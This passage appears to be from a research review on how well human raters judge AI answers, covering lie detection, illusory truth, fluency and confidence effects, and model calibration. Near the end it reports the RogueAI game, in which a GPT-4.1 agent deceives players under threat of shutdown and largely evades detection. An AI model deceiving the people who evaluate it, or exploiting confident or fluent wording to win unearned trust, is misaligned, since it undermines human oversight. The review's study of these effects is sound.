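| Judges receive background information | 63% → 74% | 52% → 75% | 57% → 75% | 0.38 → 1.32 |
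| Interviewer reveals evidence late | 46% → 54% | 41% → 68% | 43% → 62% | −0.33 → 0.57 |
| Interviewer has training in using evidence | 57% → 85% | 55% → 85% | 56% → 85% | 0.30 → 2.07 |
| Suspect tells the story in reverse order | 50% → 56% | 42% → 60% | 46% → 58% | −0.20 → 0.40 |

Accuracy rose on truths as well as lies in every case, so greater suspicion cannot explain the gains.

Expert questioning has produced the highest scores. In *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014), an expert questioned 33 people and judged all of them correctly. The 136 students who watched the recordings were right 79.1% of the time. In a second experiment, five other experts questioned 89 people about whether they had cheated and were right in 97.8% of cases. The 34 students who watched 36 of these interviews were right 93.6%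 of the time. The students asked no questions, so their accuracy depended on what the experts had drawn out. Some of that may have been confessions, since *Active Deception Detection* (Levine, 2014) recommends encouraging honest admissions, along with checking facts and asking questions that prompt liars to reveal themselves.

Poor questions can make people worse at judging answers. *Diagnostic Utility* (Levine, Blair and Clare, 2014) reported six studies in which small changes in an interviewer's questions had large effects on how well people judged the answers. In the last study, accuracy ranged from 32% to 73% depending on the questions and the judges' experience. Some questions led federal investigators, but not students, to do worse than chance. *Deception Detection* (Buckley and Fränz, 2016) repeated part of this research with international military officers. Accuracy again improved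 with better questions, and the officers who counted as experts did worse than the others.

Most of these improvements came from comparing what speakers said with facts, and few came from studying their manner. Asking people to tell their story backwards is meant to make lying harder and its signs easier to see. In one study, liars and truth-tellers did differ more in speech and movement when they told their stories this way. Yet the 55 police officers who watched these interviews were right only 58% of the time, and a later study only partly supported the method.

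Manner can even distract people from better information. In one experiment, Bond, Masip and two colleagues gave each speaker an incentive either to lie or to tell the truth. Anyone who went against the incentive would have had to stare at a clock for 15 minutes, and every speaker followed it. Observers who saw only each speaker's instructions, which included the incentive, were right 97% of the time. Those who saw only silent video of the speakers were right 51% of the time, and those who saw both were right 76% of the time.

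## Do repetition and easy reading make a claim seem truer?

A written answer has no face or voice to distract the rater, but some answers are easier to read than others. Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easy a statement feels to read, understand or recall. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists several things that affect it, including how legible the print is, how clear a recording is and how familiar a speaker's accent is. A statement is also easier to process if a person has seen or heard it before.

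People have some reason to take this ease as a sign of truth. Most speakers say what they believe, so a true statement probably comes up more often than a false one. A fact also has only one true version but many false ones. If someone invented the ice cream cone in 1924, people should hear that date more often than 1936 or 1955. A reviewer in the *Peer Review File* of a recent meta-analysis adds that ease does go along with coherence, social consensus and agreement with what one already knows. But the reviewer says people ignore where the ease comes from, so a readable font can make a claim seem coherent or widely accepted.

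The link between easy reading and truth seems to be at least partly learned, because people can learn the opposite. In a 2007 experiment, Unkelbach asked people to sort easy-to-judge statements, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", into true and false, and told them each time whether they were right. The true statements all appeared in pale, hard-to-read colours and the false ones in strong colours. When the participants then judged obscure statements without feedback, they called the pale ones true more often. A rater who never finds out the correct answers has no such chance to unlearn the link, even if a system's wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones.

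### Two early experiments

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino published the first well-known experiment on repetition in 1977. De keersmaecker and colleagues (2019) describe how participants rated the truth of trivia statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. *That's just like, your opinion, man* gives a true example, that the wife of a man jailed for drunkenness in Malaysia has to join him, and a false one, "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". On the second and third occasions, some statements were repeated from earlier sessions and others were new. Participants rated the repeated statements as truer than the new ones, and as truer than they had the time before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

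The increase was about the same for true and false statements. Repetition made people more likely to say "true" but no better or worse at telling true statements from false ones. A rater influenced by repetition would therefore accept more right answers and more wrong ones.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, varied how easy statements were to read, without repeating any. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, some in easy-to-read blue or red and others in harder-to-read green, yellow or light blue. The students called the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones significantly more often. Reber and Schwarz concluded that anything that makes a statement easier to process is likely to make it seem truer. That conclusion is broad for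 an experiment on text colour, and later research supports it much better for repetition than for legibility.

### How large is the effect of repetition?

The most thorough estimate comes from Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. They combined 366 effect sizes from 182 studies, dating from 1977 to 2025, with 31,184 participants. In a typical study, people first see statements whose truth they are unlikely to know. Later they rate how true these and some new statements are. The effect size, Hedges' g, is the standardised difference between the mean ratings of repeated and new statements, and is similar to Bond and DePaulo's d.

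Without any correction, the average effect was 0.57 (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.64), according to the *Supplementary Information* by Ye and colleagues. But imprecise studies, which tend to be small, reported larger effects than precise ones. This often happens when small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. An earlier review had also found that 96% of studies on the topic reported a statistically significant effect, which is suspiciously many. To correct for this, Ye and colleagues used a method that fits the following line to the results:

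g = b₀ + b₁ × (standard error)²

Here b₀ is the effect expected from a perfectly precise study, one with a standard error of zero. It was 0.37 (0.30 to 0.44), about a third smaller than the original effect.

Even the corrected figure is uncertain, because the method becomes less reliable when studies differ as much as these do. Many reports also left out statistics that the calculation needs, so Ye and colleagues had to estimate the standard deviation for 136 of the effect sizes. The corrected effect ranged from 0.35 to 0.44, depending on how they filled the gaps.

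The previous meta-analysis, by Dechêne and colleagues in 2010, covered 51 studies and gave two estimates. The effect was 0.39 "within items", which compares people's ratings of the same statement on the first and second occasions, and 0.50 "between items", which compares ratings of repeated and new statements on the second occasion. Ye and colleagues included only comparisons between items, so their results should be compared with the 0.50 rather than the 0.39. The closest equivalent is their uncorrected estimate of 0.57. Their headline figure of 0.37 is lower because of the correction, not because newer studies found a weaker effect.

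In one experiment, 70 people recruited at the University of Mannheim called 61% of repeated trivia statements true, compared with 51% of new ones. The statements were obscure (one was about how many days a wombat takes to digest a meal), and participants believed the false ones more often than the true ones. Some participants had to answer within 650 milliseconds, but the effect of repetition was no larger for them. Ye and colleagues also found no reliable difference in the effect between studies that limited the time for the final judgement and those that did not.

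The effect varied a great deal with other circumstances, especially what people did when they first saw a statement. The table gives corrected averages from Ye and colleagues:

| Circumstance | Effect of repetition (g) | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| First task: judge whether the statement is true | 0.10 | 78 |
| First task: something unrelated, such as rating interest | 0.42 | 213 |
| First task: only read or listen | 0.47 | 73 |
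| Ordinary statements | 0.41 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 43 |
| First shown with a sign that it is false | −0.18 | 40 |
| First shown with no sign either way | 0.43 | 287 |
| First shown with a sign that it is true | 0.70 | 33 |
| Repeated word for word | 0.36 | 350 |
| Repeated in other words | 0.63 | 16 |

These averages do not adjust for other differences between the studies. The effect did not differ significantly between the two kinds of repetition at the bottom of the table, so it does not seem to depend on seeing exactly the same words. It also did not differ significantly between true and false statements. General warnings that some statements might be false made no clear difference. When people were told that a particular statement was false, the effect reversed and they believed the repeated statement less than a new one, but this result comes from only nine effect sizes.

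Most people judge repeated statements to be truer, but Schnuerch, Nadarevic and Rouder (2020), in *The truth revisited*, analysed 38,904 judgements by 1,105 people and found a minority who reliably judged them less true. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) note that people tend to underestimate how much repetition affects them, and that the effect persists even when researchers pay for accuracy. The bonus that Wen and colleagues gave their raters for correct verdicts therefore probably would not remove it.

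### Is easy reading enough on its own?

The evidence that legible print makes statements more believable is much weaker. The experiment by Reber and Schwarz had an effect size of only about 0.13, and one by Parks and Toth found no significant overall effect of legibility. But Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke reported an effect size of 0.51 in 2008 for statements that suddenly became easier to read after a run of difficult ones, and Unkelbach's effects were above 1. Such varied results suggest that the effect depends heavily on the details of the experiment, or that some of the estimates are wrong.

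In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) retested the idea behind the 2008 experiment in two online studies. Participants read high-contrast statements faster than low-contrast ones, so the change in colour made reading easier. But neither the colour contrast nor an unexpected switch from hard to easy print affected how true the statements seemed. After combining their results with the published ones, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of colour contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought.

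This does not settle whether well-written prose is more believable. The reviewer of the 2026 meta-analysis notes that colour contrast has smaller effects than repetition, but that nobody has compared the two when they make a statement feel easier by the same amount. Contrast may be a weak way to make a statement feel easier. Wording may matter more, although the evidence here comes from single sentences. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh reported in 2000 that people find rhyming statements more believable than versions that do not rhyme, and Hansen and Wänke reported in 2010 that concrete language seems truer than abstract language.

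Repetition may also work partly through something other than ease. In 2017, Unkelbach and Rom proposed the referential theory, in which a statement seems true if it activates many ideas in memory that fit together. On this account, encountering a statement once strengthens the connections between those ideas, so it seems truer the next time, and the feeling of ease is a by-product. The Mannheim result fits this theory fairly well, because if people judged by a quick feeling of ease, they should have relied on it more when they had under a second to answer. If the theory is right, the many studies of repetition are weaker evidence about clear writing than they first appear, because a rater reading a clear sentence for the first time has not yet built those connections.

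### Does knowledge protect people?

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who knew better, an effect they called knowledge neglect. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition mattered only when people did not know the answer. The researchers used statements that contradicted facts many people know. They checked knowledge using established norms for how many people know each fact and a test of the participants themselves.

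They also compared two models of how people reach a verdict. In one, people first search their memory and rely on ease only if they find nothing. In the other, people who find a statement easy to process call it true without consulting their knowledge. Let K be the chance that someone retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the chance that they judge by ease, and G the chance that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on. The chance of accepting a false statement is then:

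knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

ease first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

The two models differ most on obvious falsehoods. Suppose people have a 95% chance of knowing that a statement is false and a 50% chance of calling it true when they guess, and repetition raises their chance of judging it by ease from 10% to 20%. If they use their knowledge first, they accept about 3% of such statements whether or not they have seen them before. If they go by ease first, repetition raises the share from about 12% to 22%. Fazio and colleagues found that the ease-first model fitted their data better.

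*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this. It modifies the knowledge-first model to allow that people may find it harder to retrieve what they know when a statement contradicts it. With this change, the two models explain seven existing data sets about equally well, so the earlier data can't be used to choose between them.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 198 people and three kinds of statement: true, plausible but false, and obviously false. Participants rated how interesting 60 statements were, then judged the truth of those and 60 new ones. Repetition increased perceived truth by 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for obvious falsehoods. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well and the ease-first model did not.

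In a second experiment, 126 students in Freiburg saw either a helpful or an irrelevant fact before each statement. One helpful fact, "Helicopters require fuel while gliders do not", came before a claim about which aircraft has no engine. The knowledge-first model again did better, although it did not fit the data well. Helpful facts did not reduce the effect of repetition, which counts somewhat against the idea that accessible knowledge limits that effect.

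The order of these mental steps remains uncertain, but the second experiment also found that relevant information improved judgement far more than repetition distorted it. The gap between participants' judgements of true and false statements was 2.2 standard deviations after an irrelevant fact and 4.1 after a helpful one, while the effect of repetition was at most 0.5. Background information similarly helped judges of lies. A rater who knows the subject will probably reject most obvious errors, however familiar they seem. Developers have most reason to worry about how an answer reads when raters do not know the subject.

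### Does judging accuracy at first sight remove the effect?

Unlike most participants in these studies, raters have to judge an answer the first time they see it. This seems to matter a good deal, because when people judged the truth of statements at first exposure, the average effect of repetition in the meta-analysis fell to 0.10, and its confidence interval (−0.03 to 0.23) includes zero.

Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of repetition in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*. In their first experiment, 527 people read 60 statements about invented products, some labeled as advertising and others as the results of scientific studies. After about 50 seconds of arithmetic, they rated the truth of those statements and 60 new ones. They rated the repeated statements as truer, and it made no difference whether 20% or 60%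 of the original statements were advertising. In a second experiment, participants judged the truth of each statement when they first read it, and later rated old and new statements as equally true.

Warren (2019), in *When false claims are repeated, we start to believe they are true*, reports similar benefits from behaving like a fact-checker and using one's own knowledge. But Ye and colleagues cite evidence that this protection fades after about two days. That would explain why participants in the 1977 experiment still showed the effect two weeks later, even though they had judged the truth of every statement in the first session. The "within items" estimate of 0.39 from 2010 also comes from people who had judged the statements before, because it requires two ratings of the same statement.

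It is also unclear why an early judgement helps. People may be retrieving relevant knowledge, which would help raters, or they may later remember their first verdict and repeat it. In that case, someone who accepted a wrong claim at first would go on accepting it. These experiments test whether an earlier encounter raises a later rating, so they do not show that people who focus on accuracy make better judgements the first time. The judges in lie-detection experiments also knew they had to decide what was true, and they were right only 54% of the time.

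### What this means for a rater who sees an answer once

Someone who reads an answer once and judges it has not had the earlier exposure that repetition experiments depend on, but the claims in the answer may still be familiar. Previous encounters with a popular misconception can make it seem truer, and the rater may never have judged its truth before. Raters who compare several replies to one prompt may also see the same error more than once. Paraphrases seem to work as well as exact repetition, so the error could become more believable by the third reply even if each reply words it differently. Judging each reply for accuracy should limit this, at least over a short session. Ye and colleagues left out studies in which people saw a statement several times before judging it, so their average does not measure the effect of several earlier exposures.

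Ease of reading applies more directly than repetition, because an answer can be easy or hard to read the first time a rater sees it. Legibility hardly matters, since raters usually see all answers in the same type. But answers also differ in how plain their words are, how concrete their examples are and how clearly they are ordered. It is hard to tell from the experiments on single sentences how much these differences matter in an answer several paragraphs long. The effect could be larger because the rater reads more easy text, or smaller because there is more to check and clear writing can make a mistake easier to spot.

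This uncertainty affects how many wrong answers we should expect people to accept. The invented lenient rater from earlier accepts 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. If clear writing made every answer seem more correct by 0.13 standard deviations, the effect that Reber and Schwarz found for print, the rater would accept about 65% of wrong answers. With the 0.51 from the 2008 experiment, the rate would be about 78%. With Aktepe and Heck's result, it would stay at 60%. The 65% and 78% figures are probably too high, because researchers usually calculate such effects from each person's average over many statements, which varies less than the impression made by a single answer.

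A developer could measure the effect of clear writing by preparing a clear and a clumsy version of each answer, with the same claims in both, and showing each rater only one. Half of the answers would be wrong. If clear writing only made raters more lenient, the true and false acceptance rates would both rise and d′ would stay the same. If it helped raters follow the argument and find mistakes, d′ would rise. The two versions would need to match in length and confidence, since a difference in either could affect belief by itself.

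## Does a confident or longer answer win more belief?

People often take a speaker's confidence as a sign that the speaker is right. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic, and it is reasonable if the speaker sounds confident more often when right than when wrong. Suppose a colleague is right half the time, and says "I'm sure" with 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Hearing "I'm sure" then raises the chance that an answer is right from 50% to 67%. Another colleague is right just as often but says "I'm sure" every time, so hearing it leaves the chance at 50%. Someone who has heard each colleague only once cannot tell whose confidence is informative.

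Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) write in *Cheap talk and credibility* that confidence and accuracy often go together outside the laboratory, though the link can be weak. To test whether confidence alone persuades people, researchers have to vary it independently of accuracy.

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, used two fictional financial advisors who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One gave moderate estimates that roughly matched how often the stocks rose, and the other was overconfident. Both predicted the right direction equally often. (Estimates of 65% and 95% both count as predicting a rise.) In all three experiments, college students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor. In the third, the advisors' confidence also affected how many correct predictions the students thought each had made. According to Wake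 Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), an early press release on the research, about two thirds of the students would have hired the overconfident advisor.

Not everyone prefers highly confident advisors. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people inclined to think reflectively saw moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones. The difference disappeared when the situation was highly certain.

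### The penalty for being confident and wrong

Confidence can also make a speaker less credible once people learn of an error. In an experiment reported in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), people compared two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. They then learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they had been doing earlier that day. After that, according to The Psychologist, people found the unconfident witness more credible.

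MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney suggest this happens because people presume confidence is a valid cue until they get evidence about the particular speaker. People then judge the speaker by calibration, meaning how well the speaker's confidence matches how often they are right. Young children don't seem to use calibration. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, children aged five and six considered an informant's confidence and accuracy, but only adults considered whether the two matched.

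Sah and colleagues suspected that feedback explained why confidence helped the financial advisors and hurt the witnesses. They asked 377 people, mostly students, to guess the weights of five strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. After each guess, participants saw an advisor's estimate and could revise their own. Some advisors expressed high confidence and others low confidence (about 95% and 30% on average in an earlier version of the experiment). Each advisor's five estimates were either all right or all wrong.

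Some participants learned after each photograph how close the advisor had been. They moved further towards the advice of accurate advisors, and the advisor's confidence made no significant difference. They also rated advisors who were confident and wrong as the least credible. Participants without feedback followed wrong advice as readily as right advice, but they moved 93% of the way towards a confident advisor's estimate and only 60% of the way towards an unconfident one's.

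A third group could buy feedback on each photograph with one of the lottery tickets they stood to win. They bought it an average of 1.58 times out of five when the advisor was unconfident and 0.63 times when the advisor was confident. Confidence swayed only the people who bought no feedback, but this comparison is less reliable because participants chose whether to buy.

Like the group without feedback, raters probably seldom find out which of the answers they accepted were wrong, because developers mostly need raters' verdicts when they don't already have the correct answers. A system could therefore give confident wrong answers for months without losing credibility. The lottery ticket experiment also suggests that raters may put less effort into checking an answer that sounds confident.

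### What people believe about AI answers

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. The probability of the chosen option is a kind of internal confidence and a rough guide to how likely the answer is to be right, but users normally don't see it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares these probabilities with what people believed after reading the model's answer.

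In the first experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, 122 people each saw 40 exam or trivia questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old. The models' internal confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' estimates had an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60, close to the value of about 0.57 that corresponds to the average judge of lies. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers had picked questions so that the models' confidence was spread fairly evenly from low to high, so the exact figures would differ in ordinary use. Even so, the models' text conveyed little of the information in their internal confidence.

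The second experiment varied the confidence and length of the explanations. Each began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and there were three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, without reasons.

The 179 participants believed answers less with each step down in expressed confidence, and believed long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare answers. In signal detection terms, length made people more willing to say yes but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers, and the statistical test moderately favoured no difference between the two. Kim and colleagues similarly found in 2025 that explanations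 increase reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026).

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence. They kept only the judgements in which "I am not sure" happened to go with a low probability, "I am sure" with a high one, and so on. In this subset, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they were no better than before at answering the multiple-choice questions themselves, because they could recognise that the model was unsure but did not know a better answer. This matters less for a rater, who only has to reject the wrong answer, not replace it.

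### Hedges on the right and the wrong answers

If confident wording makes people too trusting, AI systems could hedge instead. In 2024, Kim and colleagues compared confident answers with hedged ones, which used phrases such as "I'm not sure". People had less confidence in the hedged answers and accepted them less often. Later papers disagree about whether the hedging also made people more accurate. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports that it did not, while *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites the same study as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve accuracy.

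An experiment by Poelitz and colleagues helps explain how both outcomes are possible. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person described a piece and an AI system, GPT-4.1, tried to pick it from a set of 24. The person could not see which piece the AI had picked. The AI's messages were often vague, and some merely repeated the person's description. The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 people, who judged whether the AI had picked the right piece and said whether they would accept the move. The AI had picked the right piece only 36% of the time.

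The experiment had five versions, with about 42 people in each. One group saw the original messages. A second group saw messages that also precisely described the piece the AI had picked. For a third group, the researchers added hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, which they could do only because they knew the correct answers. A fourth group saw hedges wherever the AI's own estimates showed high uncertainty. The last group saw the original messages along with the AI's board. The d′ values here are approximated from the average acceptance rates.

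| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | d′ | How confident the AI seemed (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 0.02 | 86 |
| Message with a precise description | 79% | 57% | 0.61 | 86 |
| Description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% | 0.98 | 59 |
| Description, with hedges based on the AI's uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 0.25 | 57 |
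| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 0.90 | 83 |

With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. Hedges on wrong moves helped a lot. Hedges based on the AI's own estimates made the AI sound just as unsure, but people who saw them did worse than those who saw the description without hedges. They accepted somewhat fewer wrong moves and many fewer right ones, because they deferred to hedges that were close to random. The AI's estimates were no better than chance at separating right from wrong on these moves (an AUROC of 0.5).

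People who could see the board (bottom row of the table) thought the AI sounded nearly as confident as the first group thought it did, but they rejected most of the wrong moves. Confident wording had much less influence once they could compare the AI's choice with the instruction. The precise description helped for a similar reason, without making the AI sound any less sure.

A puzzle piece is easier to check than most facts, and the participants' choices had no effect on the game. Still, the participants judged a recorded exchange afterwards, which is quite similar to what a rater does.

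### How well do models' statements of confidence track correctness?

Models tend not to hedge much on their own. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work by Ulmer and colleagues, who found that models favour helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. Training on human ratings, known as RLHF, may contribute to this. According to Poelitz and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues argue that RLHF can encourage overconfident answers by penalising expressions of uncertainty. If raters mark down answers that begin "I'm not sure", the model will learn to say it less often, even when appropriate.

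A developer or rater can also ask a model directly how confident it is, for example on a scale from 0 to 100. The reply can go wrong in two ways. It may be too high or too low on average, or it may fail to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure the first problem by sorting answers into groups with similar stated confidence and calculating the expected calibration error:

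calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

A model that claims 90% confidence in every answer and is right half the time has a calibration error of 0.40. If it claimed 50% every time, the error would be zero, but readers still couldn't use its confidence to tell which answers were wrong, because that requires a high AUROC.

Correcting a model's overconfidence may not make its confidence any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In the puzzle game, GPT-4.1's raw probabilities implied 97% confidence on average, but it was right about 53% of the time across the full set of moves. After the researchers rescaled the probabilities, the calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.16, but the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, went from 0.64 to 0.62. In *Wired for Overconfidence*,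 Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced inflated confidence in two small models to particular internal components. Adjusting these cut the calibration error on one set of factual questions from 0.49 to 0.11 in one model and from 0.57 to 0.02 in the other. That would help a user who wants to know how far to trust the model in general, but it would not necessarily help a rater find the wrong answers.

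In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested whether stated confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Four models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Numerical confidence ratings predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance, depending on the model and the questions. The models' internal probabilities did better, at 0.62 to 0.80. On one set of questions, Gemma 4 rated its confidence at 100 more than 98% of the time.

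The confidence ratings predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer much better than they predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC typically about 0.2 higher. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects a model's readiness to commit to an answer. Four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, showed the same pattern. A statement like "I'm 95% sure" may therefore indicate fairly well whether the model will keep its answer, but still be a poor guide to whether the answer is correct.

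Models also differ greatly in how much confidence they express. In Lee (2026), *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, six models had to match three short handwritten answers about happiness to their writers, aged 17, 28 and 45. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Model | Matches correct | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
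| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

The least accurate model was the most confident, and the most accurate was among the least confident. Anyone choosing between Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 by stated confidence would usually have picked the wrong one. Raters run the same risk whenever they compare answers from different models side by side. Within five of the six models, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers. But Lee used only three texts, chosen partly because the teenager writes more formally than the adults, and the percentages come from asking essentially one trick question hundreds of times.

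Newer models did much better on another task. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models who wrote a text, without giving them a list of candidates. When Claude Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of 25% or more, it named the right person 87% of the time. Models could also predict which authors they would recognise. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the writer for 92% of stories by authors it said it knew well, but for fewer than 2% of texts by people it said it did not know at all.

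One possible reason for the difference is that models' confidence estimates reflect missing information better than misleading information. The puzzle experiments provide some support for this. When Poelitz and colleagues made the instructions vaguer, the models made more mistakes and their estimates became much less certain. When they instead added pieces that looked like the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50% but the estimates hardly changed. The models often chose a look-alike with almost as much confidence as they had chosen the correct piece. If this applies more widely, models will rarely hedge on plausible mistakes, which raters are also likely to find hard to spot.

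### People who rejected a confident AI

Confidence does not always persuade. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, 373 people read accounts of events such as car accidents and operations, and judged whether each account was true. Half of the accounts were deceptive. Participants also saw the verdict of a supposed AI lie detector, with a confidence rating on a five-level scale from "indecisive" to "very confident". Some were told that the AI was right 54% of the time, and others 89%.

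People followed the accurate AI more than the inaccurate one. But the more confident a verdict was, the more they departed from it, especially when the verdict was that the writer was lying. Their changes made the AI's verdicts less accurate or left them no better. The researchers had expected people to follow the accurate AI more closely when it was more confident.

The scale may explain part of this. The AI's verdicts ran from −50 for a certain lie to +50 for a certain truth, so someone who always gives moderate scores will be further from an extreme verdict than from a mild one. That would not explain why people resisted accusations more than verdicts of "truthful". The researchers point to people's tendency to overestimate their ability to detect lies, which explained part of the effect. They also cite truth-default theory and the social penalty for calling someone a liar.

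Unlike people in the experiments where confidence did persuade, these participants had the original statement in front of them, believed they could judge it, and were often reluctant to accept the AI's conclusion. The students who guessed weights had only a photograph of a head, and most people in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues did not know the answers to the exam questions. Confidence seems to have most influence when people have no opinion of their own, no practical way to check and no reason to resist the conclusion. Rechkemmer and Yin, whose work Poelitz and colleagues summarise, also found that the accuracy people observed in an AI affected their acceptance of its answers more than its stated confidence did.

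A rater could be in either position, depending on the question. Someone with no medical training who reads a firm answer about drug doses knows little to check it against, and will probably be more inclined to accept it than a hedged version. The same rater may reject an equally firm answer about a familiar subject if it contradicts what they already believe. This will catch some errors, but the rater will also mark down correct answers when the belief is mistaken.

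## Is a confident wrong answer like a lie?

The 54% average from lie detection research is a reasonable first guess at how well raters will do when they know nothing about the subject, but the true figure could be higher or lower. Liars usually know the truth and can reveal it by accident while trying to hide it. When a model is simply mistaken, there is no hidden truth to reveal, so its errors may be even harder to spot than lies. But raters can look up some of a model's claims, such as the correct dose of a drug, and sometimes they already know the answer. People in a laboratory can't look up what a stranger did on holiday. Raters who can use such knowledge may therefore do much better than 54%.

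### Do lies and mistakes leave traces in the wording?

Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *RogueAI*, studied something close to a lie. In their detective game, a player questions two AI agents about an incident, such as an offensive email sent from a science festival's account, and then shuts one of them off. Both agents run on GPT-4.1. One is instructed to answer truthfully. The other is the culprit and may deceive, or tell the truth when that is more convincing. Both prompts warn that the agent judged guilty will be shut off permanently, which pushes the innocent agent to be persuasive too. The player can ask each agent four questions, and neither agent sees the other's conversation.

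Visitors to a science festival in Italy finished 415 games over three days and picked the deceptive agent in 235 of them, or 56.6%. The margin of error is about five percentage points, so the players did slightly better than guessing. But choosing between two agents is easier than judging a single statement, because the player can compare them. Converted to measures that also apply to single judgments, 56.6% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.57 and a d′ of about 0.24. The average judge of human lies has the same values, so on this evidence people are about as good at spotting a deceptive language model as a lying stranger.

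Asking more questions did not help. Players who used all eight were right 56.4% of the time. Players who asked about specific facts, such as timestamps or access logs, did so in 43% of games and were right in 52.8% of them, compared with 59.5% of the other games. They were also right less often in games with a direct accusation (50.6%) than in games without one (60.2%). Both gaps could be luck in a sample of this size. Still, it is surprising that factual questions didn't help, because they help a good deal when police recruits interview suspects. But the recruits could check the suspect's story against evidence such as fingerprints, while the players had only a short case file, and both agents knew what was in it.

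The deceptive agent wrote differently from the truthful one. It used a hedging word, such as the Italian for "perhaps" or "probably", in 30% of its answers, compared with 17% for the truthful agent. It asked questions back to the player three times as often, and its answers were slightly shorter (71 words on average against 75). Candussio and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to pick the deceptive agent using these differences and the use of ellipses. The model was right in 75.6% of the games left out of its training. Simply picking the agent that wrote less was right 60.8% of the time.

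This comparison is a little unfair to the players. The statistical model learned which differences mattered from hundreds of games with a known culprit, while players found out the answer only after each game ended. The pattern may also be specific to GPT-4.1, Italian or the game's three scenarios. Still, the text contained more information about deception than the players used, and the same seems true of statements by human liars.

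Raters could not simply apply the rule to confident wrong answers. The rule works because the deceptive agent was evasive, and a confident wrong answer by definition does not hedge.

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, looked at ordinary mistakes instead. They tested the language model that Apple builds into its devices and makes available to app developers. It has about 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards. The model answered trivia and exam questions, along with some that rested on a false premise, such as a question about something that doesn't exist. It gave a confidence rating from 0 to 100 with each answer. Pandey and colleagues kept the 3,019 short answers rated at least 80, of which only 858 were right.

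For each answer they recorded 15 features that a user could see, including its length, readability, hedging words and stated confidence. The most informative feature had an AUROC of only about 0.53. A classifier that combined all 15 reached 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.57), and a more flexible one reached 0.57. Stated confidence was nearly useless because the model almost always stated high confidence, with an average of 98.8 on the factual questions.

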